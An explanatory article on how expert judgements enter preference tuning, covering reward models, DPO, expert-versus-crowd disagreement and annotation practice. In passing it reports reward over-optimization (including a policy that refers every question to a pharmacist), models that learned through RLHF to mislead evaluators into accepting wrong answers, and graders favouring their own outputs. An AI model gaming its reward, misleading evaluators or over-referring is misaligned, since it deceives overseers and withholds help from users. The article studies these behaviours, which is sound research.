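# Expert feedback as a reward signal in preference tuning: what a few expert judgements change, and how to tell

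## What expert feedback is and how preference tuning uses it

Preference tuning is a stage of language model training in which developers collect judgements about which of two answers to a prompt is better, then adjust the model to write more answers like the preferred ones. The judgements often come from crowd workers, who are paid annotators not chosen for their knowledge of the subject, but they can also come from ordinary users or other language models. Expert feedback is the same sort of judgement from someone the developer chose for their training or professional practice in the subject of the prompt, such as a pharmacist for a question about drug interactions.

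Experts are scarce and expensive, so a developer who pays for their judgement tends to end up with a small set of expert labels and a much larger set of other labels. The developer would like to know whether the small set changed anything. Following a single label through the whole process helps, because it loses information along the way.

### One question, two answers, one label

Suppose a user who takes warfarin asks a chatbot whether he can use ibuprofen for a sore knee. Warfarin is a blood thinner, and taking ibuprofen with it raises the risk of serious bleeding. The model drafts two answers. Answer A tells him in three plain sentences to avoid the combination, why, and to ask the pharmacist what to take instead. Answer B is friendly, has tidy bullet points, and assures him that a few days of ibuprofen will do no harm if he takes it with food.

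The pharmacist picks A, but a crowd worker with only a minute to decide might well pick B, because it reads better and its detail about food sounds like specialist knowledge.

The developer stores a preference pair, which consists of the prompt, the two answers, and a label saying which one the annotator preferred. Most other information about the judgement is discarded. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on the subject, Lambert describes interfaces with five- or eight-point scales and notes that developers still reduce these ratings to a binary signal for training. The pharmacist's alarm about B and someone else's mild preference for shorter answers then produce the same signal.

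The label is also only a comparison, so, as Lambert points out, the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative. If both drafts had approved the ibuprofen, the pharmacist would have picked the less dangerous one, and training would have pushed the model towards it. Some annotation guides let annotators avoid picking a winner. The guide in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) lets them answer "tie" or "both bad / cannot judge", and tells them to put correctness first and use length, fluency and politeness only to break ties.

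### From a label to a score

The standard way to turn such labels into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, the reward, and that the gap between two scores fixes how often annotators prefer one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

A gap of zero gives a 50% chance that annotators pick A. A gap of 1.0 gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%, and a gap of 2.0 gives 88%. Adding ten to both scores doesn't change the prediction, because it depends only on the gap. A score of 3 on the warfarin question therefore can't be compared with a score of 3 on a tax question.

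The probability describes a population of annotators, and the developer decides who is in it. If one pharmacist picks A and three crowd workers pick B, the scores that best fit those four labels give A a 25% chance of being preferred. The dangerous answer, B, then scores 1.1 higher than A, because the formula doesn't account for which label came from the pharmacist.

A reward model is a second language model that learns to produce these scores for answers nobody has labelled. Its loss on one pair, the quantity that training drives down, is

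L_reward = −log sigmoid(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the annotator chose (the winner), y_l is the one the annotator rejected, and r is the reward model's score. The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the pharmacist's choice 1.0 higher than the rejected answer. It rises to 1.31 if the model scores that choice 1.0 lower, which leads to a larger correction.

### From a score to a changed model

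Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, followed a recipe from earlier work on summarizing text to build InstructGPT, a tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-3. Annotators first wrote model answers for GPT-3 to imitate. They then ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which gives up to 36 pairs from one sitting, and the researchers trained a reward model on the pairs. Finally came reinforcement learning: the policy (the language model under tuning) writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. In its basic form this step maximizes the average of

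r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The first term is the reward. In the second, π(y|x) is the probability the policy gives to answer y, π_ref(y|x) is the probability the starting model gave it, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The average of that log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of drift.

How much an expert's label changes the model depends on β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, which the expert never sees. At the optimum, tuning multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), up to a constant, where r is the answer's reward. If the starting model was equally likely to write A and B, and A's reward is 1.0 higher, then β = 1 gives odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of A, while β = 0.25 gives about 55 to 1, which nearly eliminates B.

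Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. They took the optimum just described and solved it for the reward. That leaves β times the log ratio of the two probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In the Bradley–Terry formula only the gap between two rewards counts, so the prompt term cancels, and what remains is a loss on the policy itself:

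L_DPO = −log sigmoid( β · log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β · log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

The method, DPO for short, treats the change in an answer's probability since the start of training as that answer's reward. Suppose that β is 0.1 and that training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer, A, and halved that of the rejected answer, B. The implied reward gap is 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69), or about 0.14. The implied preference for A is still only 53%, so training keeps raising A's probability and lowering B's. The loss has the strongest effect on pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. DPO needs no separate drift penalty because its formula already includes the starting model.

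The 2023 paper introduced DPO. Reinforcement learning from human preferences predates InstructGPT, and Ouyang and colleagues trace it to 2017 work on simulated robots and Atari games. Both papers experimented on models that are now old, GPT-3 for InstructGPT and models of up to 6 billion parameters for DPO, but the losses are still used.

### When the score goes up and the answers get worse

The pharmacist will see very few of the answers that the policy writes during training. The rest get a proxy reward, a score that stands in for her judgement. Over-optimization occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising while the expert's own rating falls. In the warfarin case, a reward model might have learned from pairs like this one to score "ask your pharmacist" highly. A policy trained against it for long enough could end up referring every question to the pharmacist, including ones it could have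 answered.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect using a method that later work has copied. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller proxy models on its labels, and optimized against the proxies. The gold score first rose and then fell. When they picked the answer the proxy scored highest out of n, the gold score followed d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants. This curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b. The drift penalty worked much like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given d, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. DPO has the same problem even though it uses no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization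 in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula Gao's team fitted to reinforcement learning also fits DPO-type methods, with GPT-4's verdicts standing in for the true rating.

A small set of labels can support only limited optimization. Gao and colleagues found that reward models did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a more general result. The best attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the drift that the developer allows. The smaller of log M and K limits the gain, so a developer with few labels should allow little drift. Once K exceeds roughly log M, more drift only raises the risk of over-optimization.

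The logarithm is a bit discouraging, because going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, multiplies the square root of log M by only about 1.4. But their theory assumes that somebody picked the pairs without knowing which answers were good, and their labels came from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. A pharmacist who corrects the crowd's systematic errors supplies a different kind of label, which the formula doesn't account for.

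### Who counts as an expert

Researchers use the word "expert" loosely. It can mean someone with a credential. In MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons, an expert is someone with a graduate degree in the relevant domain, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). It can also mean someone with practical experience, such as a pharmacist who handles warfarin prescriptions every week. Or it can mean an annotator who passed a screening test, in which case the kind of expertise depends on what the test covered. Ouyang and colleagues screened their roughly 40 contractors for sensitivity to the preferences of different groups and for skill at spotting harmful text. This selected careful annotators but didn't test medical knowledge, so they were still crowd workers on a question about blood thinners.

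So expertise depends on both the person and the prompt. The pharmacist is an expert on the warfarin question but not on the next one in the queue, about inheritance tax. A dataset that labels each annotator once, as "expert" or "normal", doesn't capture this unless someone also matched the prompts to the annotators' expertise. Even with good matching, experts often disagree. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts on a MultiPref item disagreed 50.1% of the time.

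### Why an expert's label should count for more

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the philosopher Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Under extension, annotators apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, and the designers may overrule them freely. Under evidence, annotators report what they have independent reason to believe, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Under authority, annotators have the right to decide the matter, usually because they represent the public.

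The table applies these roles to medical questions. The questions are illustrations; the selection rules are Coyne's.

| Role | Question about a medical answer | Whom to ask | Does expertise earn extra weight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the tone be brisk or warm? | People who can predict what the designers want | No, unless the designers want the expert's standard |
| Evidence of a fact | Does ibuprofen add to the bleeding risk of warfarin? | People with knowledge of the subject | Yes |
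| Evidence of a community's views | Would patients find this wording insulting? | A representative sample, or good judges of its views | Not medical expertise |
| Authority | Should a chatbot take a side on assisted dying? | A random or representative body | No; a panel of doctors represents doctors |

Only the second row gives a general reason to prefer the pharmacist's label to the crowd worker's, because she is more likely to be right about a matter of fact. Her taste for short sentences is no better than anyone else's, yet a single label on the whole answer reflects both her knowledge of pharmacology and her taste in prose. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and choosing annotators for each. MultiPref partly does this by recording separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness.

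People often confuse these roles. Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension, since its researchers tested applicants on agreement with their own rankings and said openly that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. That approach is coherent, but a company that hires doctors, drops those who disagree with its guidelines, and then advertises a model "trained by doctors" is using extension while claiming the credibility of evidence. Designers can honestly combine the two roles only if their own preference is for the answer to be medically right. They then have to choose annotators for medical knowledge and can no longer overrule them at will.

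### Three outcomes inside one label

The preference pair doesn't record why the pharmacist picked A, so the loss is the same whatever her reason. She may have picked A because it was correct, because she thought a patient would believe it and act on it, or because B's flat "no harm" claimed more certainty than the evidence allows. These reasons correspond to three different outcomes: correctness, perceived credibility (how far readers believe an answer or are willing to act on it, right or wrong) and calibration (whether the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right).

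Training can make a model's answers more convincing without making them more correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and gave people three minutes per question to judge its answers. With a reward model built from general chat preferences, approval rose by 9.4 percentage points while correctness barely changed. With one built from human judgements of this task, the share of wrong answers that readers accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The models were small and the readers rushed, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems or to a specialist with more time. Wen, Zhong and colleagues do call their evaluators experts, and most of those on this task described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students.

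How much readers like a response is no better a guide. In *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), a user study of different styles of AI advice, the style participants liked best produced no reliable gain in their accuracy, and the style that helped accuracy most ranked near the middle for liking. Participants' own confidence rose with every style, including those that did not make them more accurate.

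Calibration is the hardest of the three to get from a preference label, because it is a property of many answers taken together. If a model says "90% sure" a hundred times, about ninety of those answers should be right. A pharmacist who reads one wrong answer marked "90% sure" cannot tell whether it is one of the ten or so errors expected from a well-calibrated model or a sign of overconfidence, and her label will count against it either way. Her preference between two answers also doesn't show whether either is right, so to check calibration, a developer needs her to judge whether each of many answers is right and then compares those judgements with the model's stated confidence.

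## Deciding whether a task needs experts

When a pharmacist and a crowd worker would pick the same answer, the crowd worker's label is just as useful and costs much less, so a developer benefits from hiring the pharmacist only where they would differ. The developer therefore needs to know how often experts and crowd workers pick different answers, and whether those differences affect the trained model.

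Few public datasets can be used to check whether a task needs experts, because most don't record who gave which label. MultiPref does, and two experts and two crowd workers labelled each of its pairs of answers, which came from six models. Its experts have graduate degrees, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *Diverging Preferences* that MultiPref's creators recruited all the annotators through Prolific, an online marketplace for study participants. Someone with a pharmacology degree who takes paid online tasks may differ less from the crowd than a practising pharmacist would.

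### How often the two groups disagree

The most direct measurement comes from a single-author preprint by Jha (August 2026). Two experts and two crowd workers judged each pair, so each group has a clear verdict only when its two members agree. Jha's main analysis therefore keeps only the 2,885 pairs (27.6% of the dataset) on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers agreed with each other. The experts' label differs from the crowd's on 23.6% of these pairs, mostly because one group called a tie. The groups named opposite winners on 9.2% of the 2,885 pairs, or about 265.

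Jha calls the 9.2% a floor. Pairs on which everyone has a clear view are probably the easier ones, so reversals ought to be more common among the rest, if each group had enough annotators to show a real majority. That is a reasonable expectation, but it isn't a proven lower bound. Including the other pairs means choosing a rule for split votes, and the answer then depends heavily on the rule:

| How to label a group that splits | Label differs | Winner reverses | Models that change rank |
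|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the pair out (2,885 pairs remain) | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |
| Call it a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| Prefer A, then B, then a tie | 44.9% | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
| Prefer B, then a tie, then A | 36.6% | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
| Prefer A, then a tie, then B | 49.8% | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |

The 2.5% is consistent with the floor because it comes from the same roughly 265 reversals, divided by all 10,461 pairs instead of 2,885. The 29.8% is mostly an artefact of a rule that turns split votes into A. MultiPref's labels favour answer B by 1.78 to 1, so a split vote counted as A will often disagree with a clear B from the other group.

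Some reversals would happen even if experts and crowd workers judged equally well. Suppose every annotator independently picks the better answer 80% of the time. Two annotators would then agree on the better answer 64% of the time and on the worse one 4% of the time. When two experts agree with each other and two crowd workers do too, the groups would choose opposite answers about 11% of the time by chance. Jha doesn't compare the 9.2% with a baseline of this kind, such as the reversal rate between two pairs of crowd workers.

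MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot conversations, is another reason for caution. Some of its answer pairs have votes from both the benchmark's authors and experts they recruited. On the 246 items where each group was unanimous, the two groups' labels differed on 30.5% and the winner reversed on 8.5%. Neither group was made up of crowd workers, yet this reversal rate is nearly as high as the 9.2% between MultiPref's experts and crowd workers. Much of that 9.2% may therefore have little to do with expertise.

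### Why the ranking survived and a reward model might not

A leaderboard ranks models by win rate, the average share of comparisons each one wins. Jha ranked the six MultiPref models by expert labels and then by crowd labels, and the order was identical. The same happened with the six models on MT-Bench. When an expert label reverses a crowd label, a win moves from one model to another, and over thousands of comparisons most of these changes cancel out.

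Switching from expert to crowd labels changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. If the models appeared equally often, each took part in about 3,500 comparisons, and with that many, chance alone should change a win rate by roughly one point. So some of the difference between expert and crowd labels is probably systematic.

A shift like this is more likely to change the ranking when the models are close together. Two neighbours swap places when the difference between their shifts is larger than the gap between them, and that difference has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The gaps on the MultiPref leaderboard were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. The two models 0.8 points apart had a 38% chance of swapping but did not. When Jha resampled the pairs and reranked the models, at least one model moved in 28% of the resamples.

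Ten models spread over the same range would be about 2.2 points apart, which gives each neighbouring pair a 20% chance of swapping. The chance that at least one of the nine pairs swaps is about 1 − 0.8⁹, or 0.87 (Jha's unrounded figure is 0.86). With twenty models it is 0.9997. The calculation assumes that the models are evenly spaced and that their shifts are independent and normally distributed, but we have only six models to check this against. Real leaderboards tend to have tighter clusters, which would make swaps more likely.

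Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, distinguishes between testing whether an evaluator ranks whole systems correctly and testing whether it orders individual pairs of outputs correctly. An evaluator can do well on one test and badly on the other. DPO trains on the gap between a chosen answer and a rejected one, so the individual pairs need to be ordered correctly.

Suppose the crowd wrongly picks a model's answer about ibuprofen and wrongly rejects its answer about inheritance tax. The two errors cancel out in the model's win rate, but a reward model trained on those labels learns both. Jha conjectures that reward models inherit the disagreement in this way, but did not test it. Only grader models, which are language models that score answers in place of a person, used individual labels in the experiments.

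The conjecture seems right about consistent errors but too pessimistic about random ones. A reward model learns from many similar pairs, so if crowd workers err in both directions on drug interactions, their errors mostly shrink the gap between the answers' scores without changing their order. But if crowd workers regularly prefer the reassuring answer, the reward model learns to reward reassurance, and collecting more crowd labels reinforces this.

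The reward model's scores aren't much help in spotting this either. Zhang and colleagues trained a standard reward model on MultiPref's majority labels. On pairs where annotators agreed, it gave the chosen answer a 79% chance of being preferred, and it still gave 66% on pairs that most annotators had called a tie. Its scores for pairs on which annotators had opposing preferences were similar to those for pairs on which they agreed. A developer therefore can't find the pairs that need an expert just by looking for small score gaps.

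The Jha data also rule out sending experts only the comparisons between closely matched models as a way to save effort. The majority labels differed on 48% of pairs for the most closely matched models and 51% for the most unequal ones.

### What the disagreements are about

An expert whose labels differ from the crowd's is worth paying for only if she knows something relevant that the crowd doesn't. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators had opposing preferences on about 39% of MultiPref pairs. They sorted a sample of these pairs by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. Length played a part in 38% of the sample, formatting in 20%, an ambiguous prompt in 20%, and differences between two ways of refusing in 20%. Factual errors and broken outputs played a part in only 14%.

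The paper's authors didn't separate experts from crowd workers, so these shares may not hold for reversals between the two groups. If they do, most reversals are about matters where a degree is no reason to give a judgement more weight. But the 14% could easily be too low for technical prompts. Three of the authors did the sorting, and a pharmacology error that the crowd missed would be easy for a machine learning researcher to miss too.

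In some fields, such as creative writing, experts and non-experts prefer different things overall. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared excerpts by human writers with excerpts from AI models, using 28 readers trained in Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes and 516 college-educated general readers. When the models were only prompted, without extra training, MFA readers strongly preferred the human writing for quality (odds ratio 0.13 for the AI text), while general readers preferred the AI text (odds ratio 1.82). Training on one group's labels would push the model in the opposite direction from training on the other's. Neither group is wrong about a fact, so the choice depends on whom the model is meant to write for.

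The MFA readers also agreed with each other more than the general readers did. Kappa, the usual measure of agreement, is 0 when two people agree no more than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. On writing quality, kappa was 0.41 among MFA readers and 0.08 among general readers. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) found a similar contrast in ratings of emotional support. Two experts reached a kappa of 0.80 on how far a reply soothed the user, while a comparable statistic for lay raters was 0.27.

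Agreement among experts suggests that they share a standard the crowd lacks, though it doesn't make them right. When experts disagree with each other half the time, as on MultiPref, a single expert's label is weaker evidence that they share one.

### Whether a grader model can replace the experts

A grader model costs almost nothing per label, but using one instead of experts risks reproducing the crowd's judgement. Jha tested three open-weight grader models on 2,500 MultiPref pairs each, showing every pair in both orders. All three agreed more often with the crowd's majority than with the experts', by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points.

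Those figures come only from pairs on which the grader gave the same verdict in both orders. In the analysis Jha had committed to beforehand, which uses all the pairs, the differences shrink to 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and two of the three confidence intervals touch zero. An earlier run of one model on half as many pairs also showed no clear effect. So a lean towards the crowd seems likely, but it is small. Swapping the order of the answers had a far larger effect, reversing the graders' verdicts on 24% to 45% of pairs.

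Jha can't explain the lean. One untested possibility is that the companies behind these models tuned them on crowd labels in the first place.

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger gap between GPT-4 and specialists. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each judged 25 pairs of answers in their own field, and the researchers later gave the same pairs to ten lay users per field.

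| Agreement on which answer is better | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4, told to act as an expert, with experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 with lay users | 80% | 80% |

A coin toss would agree half the time, so 60% is poor. The written explanations help show why. GPT-4 tended to treat longer answers as clearer, while the experts wanted short answers that a client could follow. It also overlooked advice that the experts called harmful, such as an answer that told someone what condition they probably had from a couple of vague symptoms. Still, 25 pairs per field is very few, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

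The same year, Acikgoz, İnce and colleagues (2024) were much more optimistic about the same model in *Hippocrates*. They paid $120 for GPT-4 to label answers to patients' questions, then used the 15,258 preferences to tune medical models with DPO. To check the labels, they had two doctors judge 250 items. GPT-4 agreed with one doctor on 68.9% and with the other on 83.6%, while the doctors agreed with each other on 70.8%. The team concluded that GPT-4 could potentially replace costly annotation by doctors. But with only two doctors who often disagreed, the comparison can't show whether GPT-4 was medically right or just shared one doctor's habits. The result is now mainly of historical interest.

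Newer work is more favourable to grader models, but results differ widely between tasks. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collected 13 studies that compared graders with experts and found agreement between 66% and 96%, with a median of 83%. Raw agreement can make a grader look better than it is when one answer is much more common than the others. In one of the reviewed studies, 80% agreement corresponded to a kappa of only 0.59.

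Graders do best on concrete questions. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) simulated emergency consultations and had a panel of three graders decide whether a model had given in to the patient's demands. The panel's kappa with each of two clinicians was about 0.94 or higher, as good as the kappa between the clinicians. But the panel never labelled a conversation as one in which the model avoided the issue, while the clinicians used that label for 5% and 11% of cases. One grader spotted some of these cases but was outvoted by the other two.

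On vaguer questions, the graders' errors don't go in a consistent direction. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tested four graders on 50 items about whether a model had shown suitable uncertainty, and all four were more lenient than the stricter of two independent clinicians. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), however, the grader scored clinical safety almost a full point lower than the clinicians did. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) gave frontier models and medical specialists the same comparisons. The models generally agreed with the specialists on the best system but not on the order of the rest, and GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers so much that its rankings correlated negatively with the specialists'.

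A developer can't rely on a published figure for how well a grader agrees with experts on another task. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking a grader against physicians separately for each criterion, since good agreement on factual completeness is weak evidence of agreement on safety or treatment. The developer needs some expert labels for that check, even if the grader later does nearly all the grading.

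### A pilot before hiring

About 200 pairs are enough for a first look, and they needn't cost much. Szymanski and colleagues gave each expert a $75 gift card for 25 pairs with written explanations. At that rate, paying two experts to label all 200 pairs would cost $1,200, although a busy specialist may well ask for more.

1. Take the prompts from the real task, and generate both answers with the model that will go through tuning. A general mix of prompts will hide the differences that matter.
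2. Have two experts and two crowd workers label every pair independently, with the answers in random order. Make them choose a winner, and let them mark close calls separately. About 26% of MultiPref annotations are ties, according to *ResponseRank*, and at MultiPref's rates a pilot of 200 pairs would contain only about five clear reversals.
3. Count the pairs on which both experts chose one answer and both crowd workers chose the other. If there are 18, the reversal rate is 9%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 14%.
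4. Compare that count with luck. Take every pair with two votes for each answer. There are six ways to distribute those votes among the four annotators, and two of them are reversals, so interchangeable groups should produce reversals on about a third of these pairs. If 30 pairs are evenly divided, luck predicts 10 reversals. It would produce 18 or more only about once in 400 pilots.
5. Ask another expert, with reference works to hand, to read each reversal and write down what caused it.

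The expert should also read the pairs on which both experts agreed but the crowd workers split. These don't count as reversals, but a crowd label on such a pair is close to random, so an expert's label may be as useful there as on a reversal. The developer can then use the same 200 pairs to test a grader model and to see which kinds of prompt are worth sending to people.

The causes of the reversals matter more than their rate. If the crowd preferred answers with factual errors, as in the ibuprofen case, the task needs experts. Two reversals over a fatal drug interaction can justify the cost of experts better than twenty over bullet points. If the reversals are about length, tone or layout, the developer should ask the people who will use the model, unless the intended readers are specialists.

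Some reversals will come from different attitudes to risk. The pharmacist may prefer an answer that sends every patient on warfarin to a doctor, while crowd workers prefer one that explains which painkillers are usually safer. Both answers could be accurate. The pharmacist knows better how likely harm is, but she can't tell from her training how much risk is acceptable for the sake of a more useful chatbot. The developer has to decide how much is acceptable, write that into the instructions, and have both groups label those pairs again. If the reversals disappear, the task needed clearer instructions rather than more experts.

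## Collecting expert judgements and combining them when experts disagree

Once a pilot has shown that experts catch errors the crowd misses, the developer has to collect expert labels beyond the pilot. The developer first recruits and screens the experts, then writes their instructions, chooses a format, hides where each answer came from, and tests the process on a few items. The next steps are to audit the labels as they come in and store each expert's labels separately. Two pharmacists often give opposite answers, so the developer then has to decide how to handle disagreements.

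### Recruiting and instructing the experts

A screening test should cover the knowledge that the labels will depend on. For questions about blood thinners, the developer could give applicants ten answers, five of them with a planted error, and see who finds the errors. A test of agreement with the developer's own rankings, like the one for InstructGPT, would select for people who share the developer's taste rather than for knowledge.

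For an example of written instructions, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Cost-Effective, Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation*, published the ones they gave to physicians. They tuned LLaMA-2, an open-weight model from Meta, to write clinic notes from transcripts of conversations between doctors and patients. Three internal medicine physicians compared the model's drafts for 147 conversations. For each section of a note they saw three versions, picked the best and the worst, and corrected small errors in the best one. The instructions told them to:

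- read the conversation before choosing between the notes;
- judge the patient's account and the doctor's assessment and plan separately;
- check whether the note matches the conversation, and ignore any medical error that comes from the conversation itself;
- consider readiness for clinical use, correctness, and whether the note has the required headings;
- choose as a clinician would, by asking which note would help them most.

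Telling physicians to ignore medical errors suits this task, because a good note has to record what the doctor said, even if it was wrong. If the doctor tells a patient on warfarin to take ibuprofen, for example, changing that advice in the note would falsify the record. But the instruction also means that the labels contain little of the physicians' medical knowledge. A developer who reused them to train a medical chatbot would be rewarding answers that repeat whatever a doctor said.

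The existing reference notes varied so much in format and quality that the physicians had to agree on a single "best practice" layout before labelling anything. Otherwise, many labels would have reflected the layout each physician was used to. The researchers warn that their layout reflects one group of internists at one organization and might not suit other specialists, such as orthopaedic surgeons.

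The physicians' instructions don't cover how to weigh correctness against convenience. In the final evaluation, other physicians scored accuracy, completeness and readiness for use separately. They rated the model's notes slightly higher than physician-written notes on readiness and slightly lower on accuracy. Wang and colleagues suggest that physicians may forgive small factual errors in a note that needs less editing. The differences were tiny and the team didn't test their significance, but a single preference label would have hidden the trade-off.

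Developers can find some weaknesses in the instructions before an expert sees them. *Thomson* (2026) describes a three-step check. A language model drafts the guideline from the task definition, the possible labels and the known edge cases. A person revises the draft against a list of eight kinds of weakness, some of which, such as unconscious bias, need human judgement. A second model pass then flags any remaining weaknesses.

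Experts may also improve more labels in the same time by revising the instructions than by correcting labels individually, because one clarified definition settles many later cases. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), several language models label the same texts, and experts use the disagreements to revise the codebook, the written definitions that annotators follow.

### Five ways to record a judgement

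The pharmacist can express what she thinks of the ibuprofen answers in several formats.

| Format | Expert time | Information gained | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair choice: she picks the better answer | Low, mostly reading | At most one bit, and no sign of whether either answer is safe | Taste, length and correctness end up in one label |
| Rating: she scores each answer from 1 to 5 | Low to moderate | A level for each answer, so two dangerous answers can both score 1 | One expert's 3 is another's 4 |
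| Edited answer: she corrects a draft | Moderate to high | The exact fault and its correction, plus a pair in which the edited version wins | She leaves in errors and gaps that she wouldn't have produced herself |
| Rubric: she lists what a good answer must and must not contain | High for each prompt, then very little for each further answer | Criteria that also apply to answers nobody has written yet | She forgets a criterion, or words it so vaguely that graders read it differently |
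| Written critique: she explains what is wrong | High | Her reasons, including ones nobody thought to ask about | Detail varies, and someone has to turn the prose into a score |

Nobody seems to have timed all five formats on the same task, so the time column is only a rough ordering. Wang and colleagues report that physician labelling took more time than any other step of development, even though the physicians only chose and made small edits. The team had dropped an earlier plan to have physicians edit the reference notes because it would have taken too long.

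Experts probably spend much of that time reading. After reading a long conversation and three notes, an expert can answer another question or two in little extra time. Picking the best and worst of three notes ranks all three, which gives three preference pairs instead of one. A sensible form for the pharmacist would ask which answer is better, whether each answer is safe, and why, in one sentence.

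Rating scales need a description for each level, or at least for some levels. In the clinical-note evaluation, an accuracy score of 5 meant no incorrect or misleading statements, 3 meant some minor false content, and 1 meant a significant amount of false content. Two experts can still disagree when they use descriptions like these, but the descriptions make it possible to ask why one of them gave a 3.

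Rubrics and critiques are worth the extra expert time when the developer can reuse them. The developer can use a rubric to score thousands of new answers, and can train a grader model on critiques. Neither is obviously worth the time for a few hundred comparisons that will be used directly for DPO.

### Blinding, piloting and auditing

An expert who knows which answer came from the new model may favour it, so the form should hide the source. Wang and colleagues labelled the notes "note 1", "note 2" and "note 3", put them in random order, and evened out spacing and capitalization so that formatting wouldn't reveal the source. The physicians whose preferences had trained the model did not review the notes, but both they and the reviewers were among the paper's authors, so blinding was more important.

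Random order matters for ordinary preference pairs too, and the form should record the order used. Otherwise nobody can tell how much of a tendency to prefer answer B, like the one in MultiPref, comes from its position.

Before the main batch, every expert should label the same 20 or 30 items as a trial, and then they should compare their answers. If two pharmacists disagree because one assumed the patient was elderly, the instructions need a rule about assumptions. The developer then measures agreement on new items, because the experts have already influenced each other's answers on the old ones.

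The developer can keep auditing as the labels come in by mixing in a few items with known answers and by showing an expert some of her earlier items again with the order of the answers swapped. If she often prefers a different answer the second time, her labels are noisy, whether or not her colleagues agree with her.

The last step is to store the raw data, because a developer can't recover individual labels from a majority vote. Each row should hold the expert's identity, the prompt, both answers, the order in which she saw them, her choice, how strongly she preferred it, her reason, and the version of the instructions.

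### Drafts and AI assistance

Experts can correct a draft faster than they can write an answer, but the draft also influences them, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A pharmacist editing a draft about ibuprofen may fix the dose but not notice that the draft leaves out a question about kidney disease, which she would have included if she had written the answer herself.

Having to correct errors can also discourage people from reporting them. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators checked an AI system's annotations of emissions tables. Those who had to correct every error they flagged made fewer corrections and missed more errors, although they also changed fewer entries that were already right. The researchers saw a weak tendency to underreport errors to save work. So a developer might ask the pharmacist only to mark errors, and have her or someone else correct them later.

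It is unclear whether expertise protects against anchoring. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a language model's suggestions influenced crowd workers on a deliberately ambiguous task, and the researchers leave open whether specialists would be more resistant. A pharmacist will probably reject a wrong dose even if the draft recommends it. My guess is that the same pharmacist would be more likely to miss something the draft leaves out.

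A simple safeguard is to collect the expert's own judgement before showing them the model's output. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) showed annotators the output only after they had made an initial decision, and it was still useful then. In routine work on large batches, the labels annotators gave were usually right, but for many categories they missed about half of the cases they should have labelled. The model found some of those missed cases.

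Experts may also consult AI without telling anyone. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that 34% of participants on Prolific, the marketplace that supplied MultiPref's experts, admit to using language models for open-ended questions. Experts are therefore probably more likely to use AI when writing critiques or editing answers than when making simple choices. Blocking copy and paste, showing prompts as images, and giving explicit instructions reduce this use but don't eliminate it.

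If a pharmacist pastes both answers into a chatbot and copies its verdict, the developer pays an expert's fee for a chatbot's label. If three pharmacists do this with the same chatbot, they agree more often, which makes the labels look better than they are. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* addresses this problem.

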